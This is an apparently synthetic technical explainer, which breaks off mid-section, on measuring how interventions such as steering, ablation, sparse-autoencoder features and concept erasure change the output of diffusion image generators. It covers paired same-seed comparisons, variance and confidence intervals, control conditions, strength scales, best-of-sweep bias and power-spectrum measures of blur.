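# Measuring the Effects of Interventions on Image Generation Models

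## Interventions on image generators and judgement by eye

Text-to-image models are neural networks that turn a written description into a picture. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it, in one step or many, to produce an image. Researchers who want to understand such a model, or control what it draws, often intervene on it. An intervention is a deliberate change to the model's activations (the numbers a layer computes while processing one input) or to its weights (the numbers set during training, which stay the same for every input). Researchers very often judge the effect of an intervention by generating a few pictures and comparing them by eye.

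### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Training starts from real images. The procedure mixes each image with random noise in varying proportions, which Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, a review of 81 studies, write in a form equivalent to this:

xₜ = √sₜ · x₀ + √(1 − sₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is pure noise, and sₜ is the share of signal left at step t, which falls towards zero as t grows. The network predicts the noise from the noisy image and the step number, and training minimises the squared error of that prediction.

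A network that can do this can also generate images, starting from pure noise. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise, the sampling rule removes some of it, and the slightly cleaner result becomes the input to the next step. Models need anywhere from one step to hundreds. Many models, including Stable Diffusion, run this process on a compressed version of the image and decode it to pixels at the end.

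A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers in the image network let each region of the picture use them. The seed is the number that fixes the random noise, so the same prompt, seed and settings reproduce the same image. In models with many steps, the seed can also fix noise that the sampler adds along the way, but this seems to matter little. In a small test in *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), switching seeds partway through a 40-step run made no visible difference because the starting noise had already settled the content.

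Two network designs are the most common. A U-Net compresses its representation of the image into a small, abstract bottleneck and then expands it again, while skip connections carry fine detail past the bottleneck. A diffusion transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector for each one, and each block in a long stack adds an update to every vector. FLUX.1, a transformer that several recent studies use, has 57 such blocks. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels it handles 4,096 patches of 3,072 numbers each (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*), so there are many places to intervene. Lakhani and colleagues found that most interpretability work up to early 2025 concerned U-Nets, even though Stable Diffusion had moved to a transformer with version 3 in 2024.

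### Ways to intervene

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, switches a component off to see what disappears from the image. *Patch Explorer*, by Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, presents an interface for doing this to single attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention layer. Multiplying the output of two heads in layer 9 by zero removes a unicorn's horn, and increasing their output makes the horn more prominent. The two heads have the same effect on other horned animals, which is decent evidence that they handle horns generally, though all of these effects were judged by eye.

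Activation addition, or steering, pushes instead of cutting. The rule is

x′ = x + αv

where x is an activation, v a fixed direction and α the strength. One common recipe for v takes the average activation over prompts that contain a concept and subtracts the average over prompts that lack it. Another, in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026), learns a direction for a whole class from labelled examples and applies it to every generation.

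Butt and colleagues prompted FLUX.1 for five ordered stages of an attribute, such as hair from straight to coily, with the same seed each time. The activations for the middle stages lay off the straight line between the two ends. When they increased the intervention strength α along that line, the picture kept its original look for a while and then jumped to the target. Someone judging by eye therefore can't reliably predict the picture at one strength from the picture at the previous one. Butt and colleagues propose following a curved path instead.

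A single activation usually mixes many things together, which makes it hard to know what one is pushing on. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to unmix them. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few learned features,

h ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

where each f is a direction and nearly all of the coefficients s are zero for any given input. Many of the features turn out to have a recognisable meaning. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a fast U-Net model, using activations from 1.5 million prompts and settling on 5,120 features per block. To switch a feature on, they add its direction to the block's output at chosen places in the image, and to switch it off they subtract it. Details matter here. Some models run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and adding the same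 feature in both runs makes the effects inhibit each other. Surkov and colleagues therefore add it in the first and subtract it in the second.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *D-Scope* that knowing what activates a feature does not establish that intervening on it will produce the same thing in an image. Researchers have to run the intervention and check the result.

Weight edits change the model itself, so they apply to every prompt and seed. The most studied kind is concept erasure, which aims to make a model unable to generate one concept, such as an artist's style, without changing its other outputs.

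### A worked case: features of CLIP embeddings

One researcher's project from 2024 relied on judgement by eye at nearly every stage, and was unusually open about it. It used CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared space, where a photograph of a dog is close to the words for it. Some generators, including Kandinsky 2.2, can take a CLIP image embedding (here 1,280 numbers) as the description of what to draw. The researcher trained an SAE on 1.4 million of these embeddings. Of its 163,840 features, about 58,000 ever fired. Changing a feature here changes the input to the denoising network rather than the network itself, but the logic of the test is the same as for the methods above.

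A feature's explanation is a description of what the images that activate it most have in common, such as golden retrievers or two of something. To test an explanation, the researcher took the embedding of another image, raised the feature, added back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and had Kandinsky draw the result. If the explanation is right, the new picture should contain a golden retriever, or two of something. To make features easy to compare, the researcher applied each one to the same plain template image at 7.5 times its highest observed activation and called the resulting picture the feature's icon.

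In a random sample of 200 icons, a human rater judged that 88% clearly displayed the intended change. A language model also wrote labels for the features, and the rater scored 63% of a sample of those as good or great. Reporting percentages from a random sample is better practice than most, and more informative than showing a gallery of favourites. But a rater who knows which change to expect tends to judge generously. Nobody measured how often the same rater would have approved an icon with the wrong description attached, so the 88% is hard to interpret.

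A second round used 5 million embeddings and a smaller set of features. The researcher had no good metric of interpretability, so he or she chose between training runs by looking at samples of feature pictures, and conceded that picking out interesting-looking cases could miss unexpected behaviour. A reader who looked at the pictures then pointed out that the big cat in the demonstration, which the write-up called a tiger, was a leopard. The cats in the steered pictures had spots or solid black coats and never stripes.

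### Why looking became the default

Countless different images would satisfy a prompt such as "a red bicycle by a canal", so there is usually no reference picture to compare a generated one against, and it can't be marked right or wrong like a classifier's answer. Hugging Face's *Evaluating Diffusion Models*, a practical guide that its maintainers now mark as outdated, calls the evaluation of diffusion models subjective. It warns that judging by eye is error-prone and that metrics need not correspond to image quality.

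Some of this distrust of the metrics is justified. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) points out that a successful edit that replaces one object with another scores badly on pixel distance because it changes the object. The survey adds that the conventional scores agree poorly with human preference and cannot reliably show whether a model followed an instruction as simple as changing two balloons to three. *Editing Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) gives an example in which its proposed method had a worse background error than a rival because it carried out more of the edits and blended them into the scene. The paper recommends comparing methods by human preference, or by a language model acting as judge, and using the scores for specific questions.

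An intervention can also change many things at once. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) describes tests in which erasing "Van Gogh" from a model also disturbed its pictures for "Church" and "Picasso". *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found similar damage to concepts that look like the erased one or have a related meaning. A researcher using only a Van Gogh detector would have recorded a success with no sign of this damage, whereas a person comparing the two sets of pictures side by side would immediately see the damage to the church pictures, even without having thought to check them.

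Judging images by eye takes little effort, catches many kinds of change at once, and doesn't require deciding in advance what to measure, so it is understandable that people don't go on to measure the effects.

### What goes wrong

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, made the general case against relying on visual inspection alone. It invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, it lets researchers read their own expectations into the images, and it does not scale to the number of models and settings that a real check requires. Their main example is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. Many of these maps were nearly identical after experimenters reset all the classifier's parameters to random values. The maps had looked right because they tended to trace edges, which people expect to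 see highlighted. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) raises the same concern about feature visualizations, which underpin many intuitions about how networks work internally and had no comparable sanity checks.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, looked at methods that alter a photograph until a classifier changes its label, for example from cheetah to leopard. They found that evaluation varied from paper to paper and often relied on inspecting individual examples and running small user studies, which made the methods difficult to compare. Their opening figure shows how individual examples can mislead. It has a row of hand-picked successes above a row where the change was too weak and a row of nonsense, all from the same experiments.

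They then generated 92,400 images and counted how often the procedure produced the intended class. With the same standard settings, it did so in 99% of cases for one classifier and 45% for another, a difference that a figure with four good pictures for each would not have shown.

Small samples cause the same problem even when nobody picks out the best images. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram note in *Revelio* that Plug-and-Play, an earlier and influential analysis of Stable Diffusion's features, was based on 20 images, all of humanoid figures, which limits how far its findings apply to other subjects and models.

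The choice of seed makes interventions even harder to judge by eye. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* covers about 46 million images from 1,024 seeds and two models. A classifier trained on them could identify the seed behind an image with over 99.9% accuracy. Some seeds tend to give greyscale pictures whatever the prompt, and others add borders or a large white sky. Seeds also affect image quality, which the paper measures with Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. The best seed for Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) found that some seeds are also much better than others at getting the number and position of objects right.

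Generating each picture with and without the intervention from the same seed shows whether the intervention turned a picture grey or the seed would have produced a grey picture anyway. It does not show how the intervention behaves on other seeds. If a steering direction works on 30% of seeds, twenty attempts will give about six successes, and a paper that shows only those has more than enough to fill a figure. Even without such selection, an intervention that works on half of seeds will succeed on four out of four once in every sixteen tries, on average. A reader who sees four good pictures cannot tell these cases from an intervention that always works.

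Someone who has just added a "horn" direction will look at foreheads. They can then see horns that are not there, which is the Rorschach problem, and they can also miss other changes. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students an invented dataset of step counts and body mass index that formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. The odds of finding the gorilla were almost five times higher for students with no set hypothesis than for those with three specific ones to test. The study had only 33 students and did not involve generated images, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the students' task was much like checking a steered image for its target. Raters who do not know which method made which picture, as in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), at least cannot favour one method.

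Judgement by eye fails most completely as a way to compare methods. If one paper shows six pictures of its steering method and another shows eight of a rival, with different prompts, seeds and strengths, readers can't tell which method is better. Strength alone can determine how the figures look. When Xu and colleagues doubled the strength of a feature meant to turn a dress red, the dress did not score as any redder, but the unwanted change in the rest of the picture nearly doubled. Lakhani and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation protocols among the field's gaps. Surkov and colleagues had seen strong effects while painting features onto images by hand, and built a benchmark, RIEBench, to measure them.

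### What looking is still good for

A score can miss flaws that it wasn't designed to measure. For example, many people had noticed odd blobs like water droplets in pictures from StyleGAN, an older type of generator that draws an image in a single pass. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced the blobs to a normalization step, found them in the network's internal activations even when they were hard to see in the finished picture, and redesigned the step so that they disappeared. The flaw had affected practically every image, but on the model's standard set of faces, removing it changed FID only from 4.40 to 4.39, so FID alone would not have revealed it. The paper also shows pairs of generators with identical FID and plainly different quality. Karras and colleagues suspect that the network used to compute FID responds more to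 texture than to shape.

Benchmarks for interventions have the same limit. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tests for three main side effects and acknowledges that there may be others. People will presumably first discover those by noticing a strange picture. For this purpose, the pictures should be a random sample, including failures, and the viewer should not be checking for anything in particular. Researchers can then count whatever the viewer notices.

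### Two meanings of "frequency"

People who work on images use "frequency" for two unrelated things. Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. A smooth sky is low-frequency, while edges, fur and grass are high-frequency. Kim and colleagues use this sense when they describe one late layer of a U-Net as capturing high-frequency patterns. The other meaning is how often something appears across many images, as when *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* describes seeds that frequently produce white skies. A clearer name for this second meaning is occurrence rate, which is the number of images that contain the thing divided by the number generated.

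Measuring spatial frequency takes only one picture, but measuring an occurrence rate takes a set. Either can change without the other. An intervention that blurs every picture of a dog removes high spatial frequencies but leaves the occurrence rate of dogs at 100%, as long as the dogs remain recognisable. Replacing each dog with an equally furry cat reduces the rate to zero but may barely change the spatial frequencies.

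## Comparing images with and without the intervention

To tell whether an intervention changed spatial frequency or an occurrence rate, a researcher has to take the same measurement on pictures from the unmodified model. If 45% of a steered model's pictures contain a hat, the steering may have added hats, or the prompts may produce that many anyway. The same comparison works for any scorer, meaning any procedure that turns an image into a number, such as a spectrum, a hat detector or an image-text model.

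### The effect of an intervention

Let G₀(p, z) be the image that the unmodified generator makes from prompt p and noise z, let G_int(p, z) be the image it makes from the same inputs with the intervention in place, and let s be the scorer. The paired difference for that prompt and noise is

d(p, z) = s(G_int(p, z)) − s(G₀(p, z))

and the effect of the intervention is the average of d:

Δ = E[ s(G_int(p, z)) − s(G₀(p, z)) ]

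Here E stands for the mean over all the prompts and noise that the claim covers. If the scorer gives 1 to an image with a hat and 0 to an image without one, Δ is the change in the occurrence rate of hats. In practice the researcher estimates Δ from a sample:

1. Choose prompts that are neutral on the property.
2. For each prompt, fix the noise and every sampler setting, including the number of steps, the guidance strength and the resolution.
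3. Generate one image without the intervention and one with it.
4. Score both images in the same way. A human or model judge should not know which is which.
5. Subtract the first score from the second, and average the differences over all the pairs.

The scorer's mistakes carry over into Δ. The formula also doesn't specify which prompts to use, and an intervention that adds hats to portraits may do nothing to landscapes, so a claim about "the effect" needs to describe the prompts used to measure it.

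### Choosing the prompts

If every prompt specifies a hat, the unmodified model already draws one nearly every time, so the intervention can make little difference. Prompts that specify a bare head instead test whether the intervention can override the prompt, which is harder. For each of their 100 target concepts, Xu and colleagues wrote five prompts that leave the property open and a separate set of five that specify a competing one. To test whether a feature makes a rose bloom, for example, they use one prompt for a rose in a garden and another for a closed rosebud in the same garden.

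*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of prompt design. It tests whether a steering direction found in text also works on images, and the reverse, for eight concepts such as age, cleanness and size. The three models tested generate text and images token by token instead of denoising, but the design would work just as well for a diffusion model. For each concept, a language model wrote 20 descriptions of photographs, each one to three sentences long and about a different subject. Its instructions were to favour neither end of the concept, even through word choice. One size prompt describes a traffic cone in the middle of an empty car park, and one colour prompt describes a parked car under a pale overcast sky. The prompts deliberately include the surroundings to keep more of the scene fixed.

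They then used the same 20 prompts at every strength and for all seven choices of layers, with the seed fixed at 42, so no strength could look better just because it got easier prompts. To score a pair, they showed a language model the steered and unsteered images in random order and asked which showed more of the concept, such as happiness. Half the time, on average, the question named the opposite end of the concept, so the language model could not do well just by spotting which image looked altered. The concept rate is the share of the 20 pairs on which it chose correctly, with ties counting as failures.

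The design has some weaknesses. The prompts are "neutral" in two different senses. The colour prompt leaves the car's colour open, but one of the emotion prompts explicitly asks for a relaxed, neutral expression, so steering towards happiness has to work against the text. With only 20 prompts, a concept rate of 80% (16 out of 20) is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The results also come from a single seed rather than an average over several, which matters because seeds differ so much.

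### Why both images should share their noise

A researcher could estimate Δ without pairing, by generating one batch of images with the intervention and another batch from different noise without it. The average would still be right in the long run, but it would vary more from one experiment to the next. Suppose that the scores have standard deviation σ₁ with the intervention and σ₀ without it, and that the two scores from the same prompt and noise have correlation r. With n pairs, the variance of the estimate is

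(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2rσ₁σ₀) / n

Without pairing, the last term in the bracket disappears. When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for comparing two language models on the same questions and calls the saving "free", since it costs no extra data. (Miller's own illustration puts the saving at one third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives one half.)

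Pairing results by seed can reveal an effect that an unpaired analysis would leave uncertain. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) reports an experiment that simulated an economy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Under one of the training objectives, a standard measure of wealth inequality fell by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Ignoring the pairing in the same runs gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero and so leaves open whether inequality changed. The paired interval was narrower because the paired scores were highly correlated (0.96).

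Correlations are likely to be positive for images too. According to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the starting noise strongly influences colour palettes and poses whatever the prompt, and a lion and a cat generated from the same seed often share a broad layout. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* reports a test of 40 kinds of object, each with 22 modifiers such as "wooden" or "shiny", in which the object's position, size and depth depended largely on the seed and hardly changed with the modifier. If changing a word in the prompt preserves this much of the image, a mild intervention should too. The size of r will depend on the scorer, though, because the main object may be almost the same size in both images while the sharpness of its fur differs. Miller recommends reporting the correlation along with the difference, and computing it takes one line of code.

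Pairing helps less as the intervention gets stronger. A weak intervention that adds a hat to a portrait leaves most of the image unchanged. If a stronger one replaces the portrait with a different scene, the two images have little in common, r falls towards zero, and the interval becomes about as wide as it would be with unrelated noise. The estimate is still unbiased. In principle, r can even be negative, for example if an intervention removes hats from images that had them and adds hats to images that didn't, and pairing then makes the interval wider than unrelated noise would.

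The noise can also differ without the researcher noticing. A seed starts a stream of random numbers, and the program takes the next few whenever it needs them. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a page in its diffusion library's documentation, warns that using a random generator changes its state, so a second image made with the same generator starts from different noise unless the code resets the seed. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes a subtler version of this problem in simulations. If the intervention adds or skips a single random draw, every later draw shifts by one place, and the two runs no longer use the same random numbers at the same steps, even though they began from the same seed. This could happen in an image experiment if the code draws a random control direction from the stream that also supplies the noise.

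Samplers that add fresh noise at every step are especially prone to this problem. The seed-swapping test in *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, which found that later noise made no visible difference, is weak evidence about these samplers because it used DDIM, which in its usual setting adds no noise after the start. The safest approach is to save all the noise and use it in both runs. A researcher can then check the set-up by generating each image twice with the intervention at zero strength. If the two copies differ, something other than the intervention is changing the images.

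### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher generates 200 independent pairs, each from a different prompt with its own noise, and a detector looks for hats.

| | Hat after | No hat after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat before | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| No hat before | 36 | 104 | 140 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Hats appear in 60 of the 200 images before the intervention and 90 after it, so the occurrence rate rises by 15 percentage points, from 30% to 45%. The paired differences are +1 for the 36 images that gained a hat, −1 for the 6 that lost one, and 0 for the other 158. Their mean is 30/200 = 0.15, and their variance is 42/200 − 0.15² = 0.1875. The standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is √(0.1875/200) = 0.031. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the estimated effect is 15 percentage points, plus or minus 6.

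If the researcher ignores the pairing and treats the two sets of images as separate samples, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) = 0.048, and the interval grows to plus or minus 9.4 points. The correlation between the paired scores is about 0.59, so without pairing the researcher would need about 488 images in each group to match the precision of 200 pairs.

All four counts are worth reporting, because an intervention that added a hat to 21 pictures and removed one from 21 others would leave the occurrence rate unchanged even though it changed a fifth of the pictures.

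The McNemar test checks whether the intervention has any effect at all. As *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* explains, the test uses a slightly different variance from the confidence interval because it assumes that the true difference is zero. Under that assumption, gains and losses are equally likely, and the 158 unchanged pairs drop out of the calculation. The test statistic is (36 − 6)/√(36 + 6) = 4.6, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They favour the one used here, or a variant called mid-p, over the "exact" version, which is too cautious.

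### Ten seeds of one prompt

The interval of plus or minus 6 points depends on having 200 independent pairs. Many experiments reach 200 by running 20 prompts with ten seeds each, which is easier to set up but gives less information than 200 independent pairs. A prompt for a cowboy at a rodeo will produce a hat on nearly every seed, so the intervention can rarely add one. A prompt for a man at a bus stop might gain a hat on eight seeds out of ten. Ten seeds give a fairly good estimate of the effect on one prompt, but no information about prompts the researcher didn't try.

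If each prompt has m seeds and the paired differences within a prompt have correlation c, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (m − 1)c times what the simple formula gives. With ten seeds and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7, and the interval in the hat example widens from ±6 points to about ±11.5. If all ten seeds for a prompt always gave the same difference, the 200 pairs would give only as much information as 20 independent pairs, and the interval would be ±19 points, wide enough to include zero.

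Errors of this size do occur. Miller examined a language-model reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large when he accounted for the shared passages as when he treated every question as independent. In another reading test, the difference was only 10%, so nobody can tell in advance how much the grouping will matter.

The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts. The program draws 20 prompts at random from the original 20, with repeats allowed, and averages the differences across all ten pairs for each prompt drawn. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can resample by any grouping the user specifies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions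 because different wordings of one question are not independent. When every prompt has the same number of seeds, averaging the ten differences for each prompt and treating the 20 averages as the data is simpler and gives nearly the same result. Neither method is very reliable with only a few prompts.

The best way to avoid the problem is to use more prompts. Miller considers a case where questions vary widely in difficulty and each answer is right or wrong. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and further repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions instead requires the same number of answers as asking each one twice, but halves the variance. By the same reasoning, 200 prompts with one seed each are usually better than 20 prompts with ten seeds each, unless the researcher cares about those 20 prompts in particular.

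Image pairs from different prompts can also be correlated if they share a seed, because a seed affects the image whatever the prompt. An experiment that uses the same ten seeds for every prompt therefore samples only ten draws of noise. Using different seeds for each prompt avoids this.

A published error bar may reflect only the variation between seeds. Xu and colleagues repeated their 1,000 test cases with three seeds and report the spread of the three averages, which is often around 2% of the score. This spread does not show how much the result would change with another 100 concepts, which a reader who wants to steer something new needs to know. Estimating that requires resampling the concepts.

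### Control conditions

A paired difference shows that the intervention changed the score. It doesn't show that the change came from what the chosen direction represents, which is usually what a researcher wants to claim. Almost any large change to a network's activations will alter the picture, and a hat detector may respond to whatever shapes result.

One control is to replace the steering vector with a random one. The researcher fills a vector with random numbers, scales it to the length of the steering vector, and adds it at the same layers and steps, for the same prompts and noise. It's best to try several, because a single random direction could have an effect by chance. Zeng and colleagues used this control when they tested a direction for camera height, found in images, on text. The camera-height direction changed how a model completed "The shot was taken from", shifting the choice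 of word by 4.50 on a logarithmic scale. Eight random directions of the same size shifted it by −0.17 on average, with a spread of 0.59.

Such a control would also help in interpreting their concept rate for images. A judge that guessed on every pair and never called a tie would be right about half the time, so a rate of 50% could mean a moderate effect or none. The rate for random directions would show what rate to expect when there is no effect.

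Random directions are a fairly weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction the model uses, so it may have little effect on the output. A mismatched feature is a stricter test because the model does use that direction, but for a different concept. For example, if a "dog" feature adds as many hats as the "hat" feature, the hat feature isn't specific to hats.

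Xu and colleagues used mismatched features when they tried to remove artistic styles. They picked one SAE feature for each of ten styles and counted how often a classifier failed to recognise the style after the intervention. In the configurations they selected, the matching feature removed the style in 53.8% of images from one model and 44.0% from another. With a feature for a different style, the figures were 3.5% and 1.2%. The classifier failed at the same rates on untouched images, so the mismatched features had no overall effect on the count.

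This is good evidence that the features are specific, but the control was easy to pass. The intervention acts only where its feature is more active than a set threshold, and a feature for mosaics is presumably barely active in a pencil drawing, so the mismatched intervention may have changed the image very little. An equally large push in the wrong direction would have been a harder test.

The control matters more in the configurations that the researchers did not select. One of them removed the style in 89.0% of images, compared with 53.8% in the selected configuration. Much of that 89.0% came from damage that any of the features would have done, since mismatched features also "removed" the style in 49.5% of images. The gap between the correct and mismatched features was 39.5 points in that configuration and 50.3 points in the selected one.

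Another control is to change the prompt. If typing "a red dress" works as well as adding a direction to the activations, the intervention may still reveal something about the model, but it has little practical use. Xu and colleagues generated images from a rewritten prompt with the original noise and scored how well the target region matched the description. On their main model, the rewritten prompt raised the score by 0.038 and the best single feature by 0.033. The feature changed the rest of the picture less than half as much as the prompt did, which is the main argument for using it. The comparison slightly favors the feature, because they tried it at ten different strengths and tried the prompt only once.

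An experiment can also test the effect of changing the prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) remove one word at a time from a prompt while keeping the seed fixed, to see which attention heads respond to each word. The same formula for the effect applies, with the shortened prompt in place of the intervention.

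The procedure also needs controls. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference, and positive controls, which are known changes that the test should detect. For images, a null test could compare two batches from the unmodified generator, and a positive control could add "wearing a hat" to the prompt. If the hat detector misses that change, its results for a steering direction can't be trusted. The same design sets in advance how small a change must be to count as negligible. To claim that an intervention does not affect some property, a researcher must show that the whole interval lies within those bounds. An interval that merely includes zero is not enough, because there may have been too few images to detect a change.

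### Putting strength on a common scale

In the steering rule x′ = x + αv, the size of the change depends on both α and the length of v. This makes values of α hard to compare across papers, since 5 in one may produce the same size of change as 50 in another. Most recent work first scales v to length 1, so that α alone sets the size. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) does this, using as v the weights of a classifier that learns, for each layer and denoising step, to separate activations for, say, old and not-old faces. A positive α makes faces older and a negative one makes them younger.

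Unit length solves only part of the problem, because activations also vary in size. Zeng and colleagues steered images with unit-length vectors in all three of their models, but needed strengths up to 10 in one model and only 0.5 in another to reach the point where images broke down. Activations can also differ in size between layers and denoising steps within a single diffusion model.

Xu and colleagues therefore measure strength as a fraction of the typical activation:

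x′ = x + ρ · R(t) · v

where v has length 1 and R(t) is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer and denoising step. They measured R(t) on 200 ordinary generations. A value of ρ = 0.1 then means a push one tenth as long as a typical activation, at any step and in any model. This seems the best convention at present, though equal pushes need not have equal effects, since a network can be far more sensitive in some directions than in others.

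Testing a single strength is rarely enough, because the effect can jump suddenly, as Butt and colleagues saw, or fade as the image falls apart. A sweep repeats the experiment over a range of strengths, with the same prompts and noise each time, to give a curve of effect against strength. Xu and colleagues use ten values of ρ from 0.05 to 1.5. Zeng and colleagues use five strengths on each side of zero and choose the range so that the largest one or two produce broken images. Going slightly too far shows that the sweep did not stop while the effect was still rising. Negative strengths provide a further check, because if a direction stands for age, reversing it should make people look younger.

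Zeng and colleagues compare two directions by the area under the whole curve, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A direction scores well only if it works over much of its range. Each type of direction has its own range, however, so they are comparing what each can do before images break, rather than what each does at equal strengths.

### Picking the best result

If a sweep tests ten strengths, reporting only the largest of the ten estimates tends to overstate the effect. Suppose that the intervention does nothing and that the estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same standard error. The largest will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above zero. With the standard error of 3 points from the hat example, that is an apparent increase of about 4.6 points. There is also a 22% chance that at least one of the ten 95% intervals lies entirely above zero.

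In a real sweep, the estimates are not independent, because neighbouring strengths share prompts and noise and tend to err in the same direction. This reduces the bias but does not remove it. The bias also grows with the number of results to choose from, and researchers seldom vary only the strength. Trying every combination of five layers, four groups of denoising steps and ten strengths gives 200 results.

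Choosing the best strength separately for each image is worse, because the bias then depends on the noise in a single image's score. Averaging over a thousand images does not reduce this bias, since the selection favors lucky noise in every image's score. Xu and colleagues chose strengths this way for their main benchmark, so they describe the results as best-of-sweep.

Researchers can choose the intervention's strength on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another, so that luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the reported result. For example, they might run the full sweep on 100 prompts, choose a strength, and then measure its effect on 200 new prompts with new seeds. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* used the same approach to compare 1,024 seeds. Some of the best seed's advantage could have been chance, but the ranking was much the same when the researchers scored the seeds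 again on 10,000 new prompts, so most of the differences between seeds are real.

A researcher who wants to report every setting can instead correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* offers Holm's method, among others. For ten tests, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction has to count every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper.

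If the results haven't been checked on a second set of prompts, comparing the best configuration with the runner-up gives some idea of how much luck affected the choice. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their style-removal configurations using the same images on which they report the results. For one model, the best configuration removed the style in 53.8% of images and the next best eligible one in 38.0%, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. For the other model, the top two scored 44.0% and 41.5%, so the choice between them may well have been luck, and the 44.0% is probably a little too high.

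## Spatial frequency as a measure of blur and detail

The natural way to score blur, grain and lost texture in a paired comparison is with the image's power spectrum, which measures how strongly brightness varies at each spatial frequency. Blurring an image lowers its power at high frequencies, and adding grain raises it. The calculation uses no labels, prompt or trained model, so classifier errors can't affect the result.

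### From pixels to a spectrum

Researchers usually measure spatial frequency in cycles per pixel. Stripes that repeat every ten pixels have a frequency of 0.1. The finest possible stripes alternate between light and dark from one pixel to the next, so the highest frequency along a row or column is 0.5. Diagonal patterns can reach about 0.71.

The calculation has six steps:

1. Convert the image to brightness, for example as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.
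2. Subtract the mean brightness, so that a picture that is merely lighter overall does not appear to have more coarse structure.
3. Apply the two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions.
4. Square the magnitude of each wave to get its power.
5. Average the power over rings of equal frequency.
6. Compare the same frequency bands in the two images.

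For an image m pixels wide and n pixels high, with brightness I(x, y), the Fourier transform and the power are

F(u, v) = (1/mn) Σₓ Σᵧ I(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/m + vy/n))

P(u, v) = |F(u, v)|²

Here u and v count the cycles across the width and the height. Each F is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its angle, the phase, gives the position of the crests. The powers of all the waves add up to the variance of the brightness, which is a useful check on the code.

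The radial power profile is the average power in each ring:

P̄(f) = (1/N_f) Σ P(u, v), summed over the N_f waves whose frequency √((u/m)² + (v/n)²) falls in the ring around f

*CSFlow* (Galinska, Pogodzinski and Lenssen, 2026) uses this definition to measure the typical power in a model's training images. Averaging over a ring discards direction, so vertical and horizontal stripes of the same width give the same profile.

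The Fourier transform also treats the image as one tile in an endlessly repeating pattern. Where a bright sky at the top of one tile meets dark ground at the bottom of the next, the jump adds high-frequency power that doesn't come from detail in the picture. Fading the image towards its mean near the borders before the transform reduces this problem, but both images in a pair need the same treatment.

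### Ratios between bands

The most common single number is the high-frequency energy ratio, the share of all power that lies above a cut-off. Oh and Park (2026), in *Attention Frequency Modulation*, define it in two stages. They add up the power in each ring b and divide by the total, then add the shares of the rings beyond the cut-off radius r_c:

E(b) = Σ P(u, v) in ring b / Σ P(u, v) over all waves

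ρ = Σ E(b) over rings with radius above r_c

Their default cut-off is a quarter of the maximum radius, or about 0.18 cycles per pixel, so waves shorter than five or six pixels count as high-frequency. About 90% of the waves in a square image lie beyond that radius, so an image of pure noise has a ratio of about 0.90.

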